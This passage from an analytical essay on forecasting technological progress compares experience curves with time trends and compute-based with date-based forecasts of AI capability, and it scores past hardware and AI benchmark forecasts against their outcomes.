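Suppose a is 0.20, b is 0.20, d is 0.10 and ε is 1. Cost then falls by 0.275 a year and production grows by 0.375, so a forecaster who divides the first rate by the second gets an exponent of 0.73. That exponent implies that cost falls 40% with each doubling of production, but the true effect of production is 13%. With no learning (b = 0), the same calculation would still give a 37% fall.

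The Second World War makes it easier to test whether production itself lowers costs. US military spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and orders depended much more on battlefield needs than on weapon prices. Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so cumulative production didn't simply rise in step with time. For example, monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

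Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime data and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with a steady trend over time.

| Data | Series | Fall in cost per doubling | Share from production experience | Share from time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 4% | 40% | 60% |
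| Contract prices, by military branch | 7 | 7% | 46% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that cumulative production and a time trend independent of it contributed to falling costs in roughly similar proportions. If that split held for transistors and cumulative production grew half as fast, their cost would fall about 40-fold in ten years. The fall would be 12-fold under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production alone, and 150-fold under Moore's law, which ties it to time alone.

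The contract-price result is the weakest of the three. The effect of experience is not statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The labour data are an imperfect measure of cost, because new machinery can reduce the hours per aeroplane without reducing the total cost by as much. The munitions data contain only two cost figures per product. The split between experience and the time trend also depends on guesses about pre-war production, although the time trend's share never exceeded about 70% under plausible guesses.

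The time trend includes anything that lowered costs across many products, such as better machine tools or wartime research. These advances took a lot of effort, so the trend does not measure progress without effort. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product, so they could not separate the effect of this effort from the rest of the trend.

The wartime evidence also comes from products, such as armoured cars, that are very different from microprocessors. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, and learning by doing should be strongest under those conditions, whereas most improvement in computing comes from new designs. The wartime evidence makes it more credible that production can lower costs, but it is a poor guide to how much of the progress in chips came from making more of them.

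### The research behind Moore's law

New designs come from research, so a forecaster who leaves research out can easily overestimate the effect of production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that fitting a curve to production alone means counting every saving from research as learning by doing. It describes a two-factor version of the curve that gives research spending its own exponent.

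Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As their fuller working paper (2017) explains, they added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of transistors per chip, which they took to be a constant 35% a year, by that number. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, so it halved about every ten years.

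The estimated fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold, if only the share of research that appears in semiconductor patents counts, to 26-fold under a broader definition of research spending. Using Intel's spending alone gives 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing data on early firms would exaggerate the fall. The calculation also assumes that Moore's law has not slowed recently, so it would understate the fall if there was a slowdown.

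These figures rule out the simplest effort model, in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. With 18 times as many, transistor counts would now double about every six weeks. A more plausible model has each advance make the next one harder:

growth rate = constant × researchers / (transistors per chip)^β

If growth holds at 35% while the number of researchers rises 6.8% a year, β must be about 0.19. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, transistor counts would rise about 14-fold over ten years instead of 32-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.4.

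That forecast is reliable only if research caused the progress. Research spending and transistor counts have also both risen smoothly, and a growing chip market could have paid for the research as well as resulted from it. Chip research has no equivalent of the wartime experiment.

### Predicting the rate from patents

Patents provide a different kind of covariate that helps predict which technologies improve quickly. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) found a correlation of 0.76 between a technology's rate of improvement and the average number of citations its patents received within three years of publication. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) tested several patent-based measures on 30 technologies, repeatedly fitting each measure to some of the technologies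 and predicting the others. The most reliable was centrality, which measures how well connected patents are in the whole US citation network. It accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

This suits partial pooling well, because a forecaster can pull a short series towards the drift predicted from its patents instead of a plain group average. In the worked example at the start, five yearly changes averaged 0.60, the group average was 0.40 and true drifts had a standard deviation of 0.10. If patents explained 64% of the variance in true drifts, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.06, and the series' own data would get a weight of about 0.17 instead of 0.36. With a patent-based prediction of 0.50, the estimate would be 0.52 instead of 0.47, which would raise forecast ten-year growth from about 110-fold to about 180-fold.

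Patents are most useful for forecasting new kinds of chips that have no performance record. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extends the approach to 1,757 technologies, covering the whole US patent system. Researchers have measured performance for only a small fraction of these, so most of the estimates are hard to check.

Centrality does not measure effort, however. A technology could have central patents because it draws on ideas that are advancing quickly in other fields. Magee and others, whom Lafond and colleagues cite, found steady exponential falls in cost even where the yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patent counts are a fair measure of effort, that is evidence against the fifth view. The evidence from centrality mostly concerns differences between technologies, so it gives little help in predicting when one of them will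 speed up or slow down.

### Forecasting the covariate

A covariate improves a forecast only if the forecaster can predict it well enough. Based on the transistor estimates, the 95% range for cost in ten years extends about 5.1-fold in either direction under Wright's law if future production is known, compared with 5.7-fold under Moore's law. If the forecaster has to extrapolate production from its past values, and shocks to production are independent of shocks to cost, the range under Wright's law widens to about 6.6-fold, more than the 5.7-fold under Moore's law.

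Adoption curves are one way to predict production, but Wagenvoort's early forecasts of adoption were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size in cumulative production would make the predicted cost wrong by a factor of about 2.2 for transistors and 1.4 for solar modules, whose cost falls 23% per doubling. Predicting AI performance from training compute has the same difficulty.

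A government or company that can decide how much to produce doesn't need to forecast production, and it can't use a time trend to estimate the effect of its decision. If a policy raised the yearly growth of log cumulative solar production from 0.32 to 0.42 for ten years, Wright's law implies that modules would be about 32% cheaper at the end than without the policy. If only half of the historical relationship is causal, they would be about 17% cheaper.

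## Whether AI performance follows the date or the compute

Some forecasters extend trends in AI performance over time. Others first forecast how much compute companies will use for training and research, then predict performance from that. The two methods give similar forecasts while compute keeps growing at its usual rate, but different ones once that growth slows or speeds up sharply.

How much they differ depends partly on algorithms, the methods that turn compute into a capable model. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold in a year, a company needs 3.5 times less compute to train an equally good model. In the table's baseline, training compute grows fivefold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. The table gives the new doubling time if compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year or rises to tenfold.

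| What the time horizon depends on | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The date alone | 7 months | 7 months |
| Training compute, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year regardless | 9 months | 6 months |
| Training compute, with algorithmic progress proportional to compute growth | 12 months | 5 months |

After five years of slower compute growth, the time horizon would be about 380 times its starting length if only the date mattered, 90 times if algorithms kept improving regardless, and 29 times if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute.

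### Why past data hardly separate the two

Compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so curves fitted to compute and to the date have nearly the same shape, just as Wright's law and Moore's law do when production grows steadily. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted two straight lines to each of two general measures of leading models' ability, one against release date and one against the logarithm of training compute. All four lines explained more than 91% of the variation.

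A forecaster who includes both predictors can learn the effect of compute only from models whose compute was above or below its trend:

standard error of compute's effect = scatter in performance / (scatter of compute around its trend × √number of models)

Here the effect is the percentage rise in performance for each 1% increase in compute, and both scatters are standard deviations in natural logarithms. In the example above, the effect would be 0.74 if compute explained the whole trend and zero if the date did. Suppose there are 20 models whose horizons have a scatter of 0.40 and whose compute is typically within about 20% of its trend. The standard error is then about 0.45, which is too large to distinguish an effect of 0.74 from zero. If compute typically differed from its trend by a factor of seven, the standard error would be about 0.045.

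Comparing models of different sizes that one company trained with the same methods shows how performance changes with model size, but not whether the company would have discovered better methods more slowly with less compute. To learn that, a forecaster needs data from companies or periods in which the growth rate of compute changed.

### The compute-slowdown model

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, as in the last row of the table. Their model has three steps, and all its growth rates are yearly changes in logarithms.

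1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. The horizon grows at γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency), where γ is a constant.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because ideas get harder to find, progress fades unless experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run, efficiency grows at r × growth of experimental compute, where r is another constant.
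3. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the horizon grows at γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth. For a fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold, the calculation is:

new doubling time = 7 months × ln 5 / ln 2.5 = 7 × 1.61 / 0.92 = 12.3 months

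The paper derives this rule from the steady growth of both compute and the time horizon between 2019 and 2025. But the claim that slower compute would slow algorithms comes from the second step, which is an assumption. The past record would look the same if algorithms had improved by a fixed percentage every year regardless of compute. The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up research on their successors without needing more chips.

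Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The first step of the model implies that, for a fixed set of algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained with much the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and also ran Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

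Whitfill and colleagues fitted 30 data points with a single slope for compute and a separate level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which gave the biggest relatively little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, which raised the share explained to 94.9%.

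The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that slope, fivefold yearly growth in training compute would double the horizon only about every 11 months. The trend is a doubling every seven months, and the paper attributes the difference to algorithms that improve about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. However, the 95% interval for the 3.5-fold figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

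The results support the first step of the model, although Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive. The results can't support the second step, because the test holds algorithms fixed and so can't show what makes them improve.

### OpenAI's spending and the projected delays

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported by The Information, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

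With the slowdown, AI can do tasks that take a person a month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the growth rate halves, a milestone due one year into the slowdown on the old trend arrives a year late, and one due four years in arrives four years late.

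A slope that declines as compute grows fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation. It also lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

These dates look too late given METR's more recent estimates, which show that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by November 2026. The speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the proportional rule. If compute was growing fivefold a year when the horizon doubled every seven months, it would have to grow about 23-fold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Either something besides total training compute caused the speed-up, or Epoch AI's estimates leave out some of the compute that mattered.

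### Date and compute as predictors of benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared release date and training compute as predictors in hindcasts, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. Their one-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from either one with an S-shaped curve. Their two-step methods predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

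The analysis used two general measures of AI performance, Elo and PC-1. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, so it doesn't require a benchmark. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, which was around 80% in earlier work.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then added each group to the fit before predicting the next. They measured errors only for frontier models, those that performed best for their date or amount of compute. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

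| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasts used the release date to predict a general measure, then used that measure to predict performance. When performance was forecast directly, compute was a slightly better predictor than date. These small differences are weak evidence because few models were at the frontier. The date and compute results can also be based on different models, since a model can be at the frontier for its date but not for its compute. In addition, the hindcasts used the later models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

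Compute predicted benchmark scores much better than the date did in a separate test on all the models instead of only the frontier. This test used only the second step, from a predictor to a benchmark score. The error was 10.2 points for compute and 14.6 for the date, compared with 6.8 for PC-1 and 8.0 for Elo. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so the date can't show which will do better. But at the frontier, the date reflects both more compute and better algorithms, whereas a curve based on compute leaves out later improvements in algorithms. A forecaster who wants to know how good the best model will be next year therefore needs the date, or some other measure of algorithms, even if compute causes much of the progress.

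### Compute and researchers over the long run

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied a longer period with a standard economic formula:

research output = productivity × (computing power)^0.20 × (number of researchers)^0.80

The exponents come from labour's share of value added, not from a fit to the data. In research organisations about 80% of value added goes on pay, and in a competitive market that share should equal the contribution of labour. This leaves an exponent of 0.20 for computing power. The stock of computing power roughly doubled every two years, which alone would double output every ten years, about as fast as the numbers of AI papers and patents grew.

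AI performance grew faster, with an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing power rose, a change their main calculation ignores. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If the compute available for AI doubled every six months, as the training compute of leading models did over those years, performance that grows with compute to the power of 0.20 would double every two and a half years.

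This makes the role of compute plausible, but faster compute growth is an after-the-fact explanation for the mismatch. A plain exponential in time could also fit these series well, since most rise at fairly steady rates. The benchmark index has only 14 yearly observations.

### Why the date might still forecast better

Some forecasters accept that progress needs investment but still prefer to fit a straight line against the date, because they think several influences roughly cancel. For example, ideas get harder to find, but better tools make research faster. Some research also has to happen in order, because engineers need the results of one generation before they can design the next, so doubling the budget does not halve the time it takes. The history of chips gives this view some support, since forecasts of hardware costs based on Wright's law were no more accurate than those based on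 Moore's law.

If a very large cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow progress somewhat. AI also differs from chips because an AI company can get a better model directly by using more compute to train a larger one, whereas chip makers learn by producing and studying many chips.

The forecast can also depend on whether a model uses yearly or cumulative investment. While spending grows fivefold a year, both measures rise at the same rate and give the same forecast. If spending then stays flat, a model based on yearly spending predicts that progress from spending stops at once. An experience curve uses cumulative spending, which still grows 1.8-fold in the first flat year and 1.4-fold in the second, so it predicts that progress slows more gradually.

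### How fast AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI computing power has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's earlier estimate, partly because that period includes the rapid growth of 2023.

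Spending at the leading companies is rising faster than this. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $433 million for the whole of 2023, but almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, tripling spending over a year buys about 4.5 times as much computing power.

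No company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. If a company has a tenth of all AI compute and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it will need the entire supply in about five years. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading companies' share still has room to rise. But it notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a sharp acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. OpenAI projects that growth will slow from about 2028, whereas Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030.

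### Compute that the estimates miss

Companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so Pimpale and colleagues used only the date to forecast future performance. Outsiders' estimates of compute contain errors, and random errors in a predictor make its effect look smaller. If the errors are as large as the models' real differences from the compute trend, the estimated effect of compute is half the true one, and the rest is attributed to the date. The date can therefore look like the better predictor only because it is known exactly.

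Training compute is also an incomplete measure when it covers only pretraining. Lorica attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o, which had about the same pretraining loss, to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

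These later stages could explain why the time horizon grew faster without a similar jump in total training compute. Companies started with little reinforcement learning, so the compute they used for it could grow much faster than the total. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, its growth must slow to match. According to Epoch AI, companies also began to use more compute at run time in the same few months, and models began to reason at length before answering. The timing alone therefore can't show how much each change contributed.

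Run-time compute also makes total spending on compute a less reliable guide to research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough measures of demand grow about tenfold. A company could double its compute budget without having any more compute for training if customers used all the extra chips.

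### Algorithms that depend on compute

Many new methods help more in larger training runs, which a forecast misses if it adds compute and algorithms as separate contributions. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A company that stopped increasing its compute would miss the larger gain even if it knew about the method. Some apparent progress in algorithms would therefore disappear if compute growth slowed, even with experiments continuing as before.

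However, AI itself may add research labour faster than companies can hire people. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. In their calculation with human researchers, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that staff would grow only 1.6-fold a year. If agents can find better algorithms without many large experiments, a slowdown in compute would reduce progress by less than the model predicts. But agents also run on chips, so a severe shortage would limit them too.

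### What a change in spending would reveal

Suppose compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. A forecast based on the date would still give tenfold growth in the time horizon over the next year. A forecast based on compute would give about sixfold growth if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, and just under fourfold if they slowed in proportion. The two compute-based forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and 2.4 after two, so it might take two years to tell them apart. Delays between buying chips and releasing a model would make the wait longer.

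The reason for the slowdown would matter as much as its size. If investors cut spending because progress had disappointed them, spending and progress would fall together even if compute had little effect. A shortage of power or chips that affected one company but not its rivals would be a better test, much as wartime orders were a better test of how production affects cost.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly during the two years when, according to gw, the company failed to scale up pretraining, and then fell much faster. This suggests that loss depends more on compute and accumulated research than on the date. But OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024, during those same two years, so they can't have depended on pretraining compute alone.

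Differences between companies offer another test. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, which a single trend by date can't explain. If each speed-up followed a rise in that company's own compute for reinforcement learning or experiments, the case for compute would be much stronger. To check this, outsiders would need both companies' compute records, broken down by use.

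## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In hindcasts, such as those of the random walk, Wright's law and the Step And Wait model, whoever chose the method already knew roughly how the technologies had turned out. Careful design can't fully remove this weakness. Forecasts published before the outcome avoid it, but there are far fewer of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, found little work on how well long-range forecasting does. It mentions a suggested limit of about five years for forecasts of world politics, but notes that Moore's law was a good guide to semiconductors for nearly 50 years.

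### Lists of predicted inventions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

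Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. That wording is loose, but they also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. Muehlhauser infers from those odds that they must have given everything on the main list a chance above 83%. If so, they should have expected at least 83 successes, but got about 45.

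Other scored collections of forecasts give very different results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, review several of them and add their own collection of 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020.

| Forecasts | Forecast lead | Score | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | 45% | Panel's average rating was "good" or better |
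| Mixed technologies (Fye and others, 2013) | 1 to 10 years | 38–39% | Event came within 30% of the lead, early or late |
| Mixed technologies (Fye and others, 2013) | 11 years or more | 14% | Same |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 years | 72% | Assessors agreed with the yes or no |
| 81 military technologies | 20 to 29 years | 76% | Technology exists anywhere, with partial credit |

The lead times in the table do not by themselves explain the scores. Only the study by Fye and others applies one rule to short and long leads, and there accuracy fell by more than half beyond ten years. The military forecasts look five times as accurate at even longer leads, but Kott and Perconti used a much easier test to score them. If someone forecasts a laser-guided tank shell in 20 years and it arrives after 12, Kott and Perconti's rule counts the forecast as a success, while Fye's rule, which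 allows an error of six years, counts it as a failure because the shell came eight years early.

Kott and Perconti's assessors, ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, had to interpret some vague statements, and they judged the forecasts two years before the target date. Nobody counted the important technologies that the forecasters did not mention. Kott and Perconti call this omission a profound limitation, and it applies to nearly every such collection of forecasts.

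### Why computing did better

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than others in both reviews that report results by field. In Albright's, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the eight other fields. In Kott and Perconti's, forecasts about sensing, communication and information processing scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, a statistically significant difference. Albright's review averages only about 11 forecasts per field (100 across nine fields), so the standard error on the 80% score is about 12 percentage points.

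Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. That is plausible, but a yes-or-no forecast is also more likely to come true when a field moves faster than anyone expects. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), which also reviews Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, argues that extending the trends of 1966 would have predicted too much progress in materials, transport and drugs, and too little only in electronics. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" would have come true whether the cost of computing fell a thousandfold or a millionfold. The 80% figure therefore shows that optimism about computing was justified, but it is weak evidence that anyone in 1967 could have forecast the price of computing.

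### Experts against curves

Energy technology provides the best direct comparison between expert judgement and fitted curves. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six technologies for which experts had earlier given probability ranges for future costs. They used Moore's law and Wright's law to produce ranges from similar starting dates, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The curves' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it.

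For almost all of the technologies, costs fell faster than either the experts or the curves predicted. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. The comparison also slightly favored the curves, because the experts made real forecasts while the curves were hindcasts, and a researcher in 2021 already knew that Moore's law and Wright's law were the curves worth testing.

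Expert forecasts of battery prices have been far too high. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The article's preferred model is a learning curve in which cost falls 28% with each doubling of production. This curve explains 99% of the variation in past prices, but that close fit doesn't show that someone using the curve would have forecast the 2024 price.

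Expert judgement may still be useful where no cost record exists. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that asks experts to rate a design's complexity and how much it needs to be customised for each customer, which they can judge reliably, instead of asking them to predict its cost. It then looks up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is a form of pooling in which experts choose the group. It could suit a new kind of chip, though nobody seems to have tested it on one.

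### Hardware forecasts made ten or more years ahead

A numerical forecast is more informative than an entry on a list of predicted inventions because the size of its error can be measured. The table covers six such forecasts from four publications: Gordon Moore's articles of 1965 and 1975, Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and the 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a joint plan by the world's chip makers. The last column shows the forecast divided by the outcome.

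| Forecast | Lead | Forecast value | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore 1965: growth in components per chip by 1975 | 10 years | about 1,000-fold | about 500-fold | 2 |
| Moore 1975: growth in components per chip, 1980 to 1990 | 15 years | 32-fold | 28-fold | 1.1 |
| Kurzweil 1999: calculations a second from a $1,000 PC in 2009 | 10 years | 1 trillion | about 1 trillion | 1 |
| Kurzweil 1999: calculations a second from a $4,000 computer in 2019 | 20 years | 20,000 trillion | 70 to 540 trillion | 40 to 300 |
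| Roadmap 2001: processor clock speed in 2016 | 15 years | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz | 7 |
| Roadmap 2001: half the spacing between lines on a memory chip in 2016 | 15 years | 22 nanometres | about 18 nanometres | 1.2 |

Moore first forecast ten doublings in ten years, from about 60 components to about 60,000, and later recalled that the industry had managed nine. For his 1975 revision, which was to take effect by about 1980, the outcome in the table is based on Burg and Ausubel's average doubling time of 25 months for transistors per chip. Over thirty years instead of ten, the forecast is still only 1.5 times too high.

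Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 came from the same book and the same accelerating curve. The 2009 forecast was about right for a PC with a good graphics card, though the main processor alone was more than ten times too slow. The 2019 forecast was far too high. After inflation, $4,000 in 1999 was about $6,100 in 2019, enough for five of that year's best consumer graphics cards with nothing left for the rest of the computer. Together the cards could do about 70 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or roughly 540 trillion of the simpler 16-bit operations used in AI. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond's method, with their estimates for transistors and correlated shocks, gives a 95% range of about 40-fold either way over 20 years. Kurzweil's error is near the edge of a range that wide if measured in 16-bit operations, and well outside it if measured in 32-bit operations.

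The roadmap's two forecasts had the same lead time and many of the same contributors. Chip makers shrank memory cells slightly faster than planned, but clock speeds, which the roadmap had assumed would grow about 21% a year, nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. A forecaster who used feature size to predict clock speed would have been right about feature size but overestimated clock speed by a factor of seven.

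Moore's law and the roadmap were also targets. Companies planned products and factories around them, and a firm that fell behind risked losing customers, so the forecasts helped cause the progress they predicted. These six are also not a fair sample of hardware forecasts. People remember Moore's because it succeeded and the clock-speed forecast because it failed, and nobody has kept a list of the ordinary ones.

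### Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

No numerical forecast of AI benchmark scores is old enough for a ten-year test. The best-known early set dates from August 2021, when the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%, about the level they had expected in 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the outcome was 68%.

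In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of machine-learning research problems. For the first two, they made one forecast for a simple agent and another for the best available one, because better tools and instructions could nearly double a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

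The table compares these forecasts with scores that developers and benchmark operators published, and adds three others that the following paragraphs explain.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021: MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | 38 points too low |
| August 2021: MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | 10 points too low |
| February 2025: SWE-bench Verified, January 2026, best agent | 87% | 81% | 6 points too high |
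| February 2025: same, simple agent | 54% | 74% | 20 points too low |
| February 2025: Cybench, January 2026, best agent | 66% | 77% in ten attempts | about 10 points too low |
| February 2025: RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | no comparable score | not scored |
| March 2025: METR's trend, extended to November 2026 | 7 to 12 hours | about 40 hours | 3 to 6 times too low |
| April 2025: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% | 10 points too high |
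| January 2026: time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | 1.7 times too low |

The outcomes for SWE-bench Verified are Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 80.9%, reported by Anthropic, and 74.4%, obtained with a very simple public agent. Opus 4.5 reasons at length before it answers. Pimpale and colleagues based the simple-agent forecast on methods without this extra computation, and they warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too low. The Cybench figure is Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, which is generous because the model had ten attempts at each task.

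Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best agents would reach 90%. For SWE-bench Verified, their central date was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the forecast was off by about a month, although the same method had forecast too high a score for January. For Cybench, the central date was December 2026 and the range began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in February, before the range began, but this is a lenient count because it allowed up to 30 attempts at each task.

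The RE-Bench forecast can't be scored in the same way. METR, which created the benchmark, now uses its tasks as part of the time-horizon suite, and there seems to be no published average that matches the one Pimpale and colleagues forecast. They expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but their range, from August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that it is hard to prove wrong.

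One forecast in the table was too high because it overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. The best score when GPT-5 came out that month was 75%, up from about 64% in April, as a commenter on tdo's (2025) *tdko's Shortform* pointed out. That was about half the predicted gain. Fifteen months later, the scenario looked too slow on another measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the effect of AI on AI research several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times).

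### Forecasts of the time horizon

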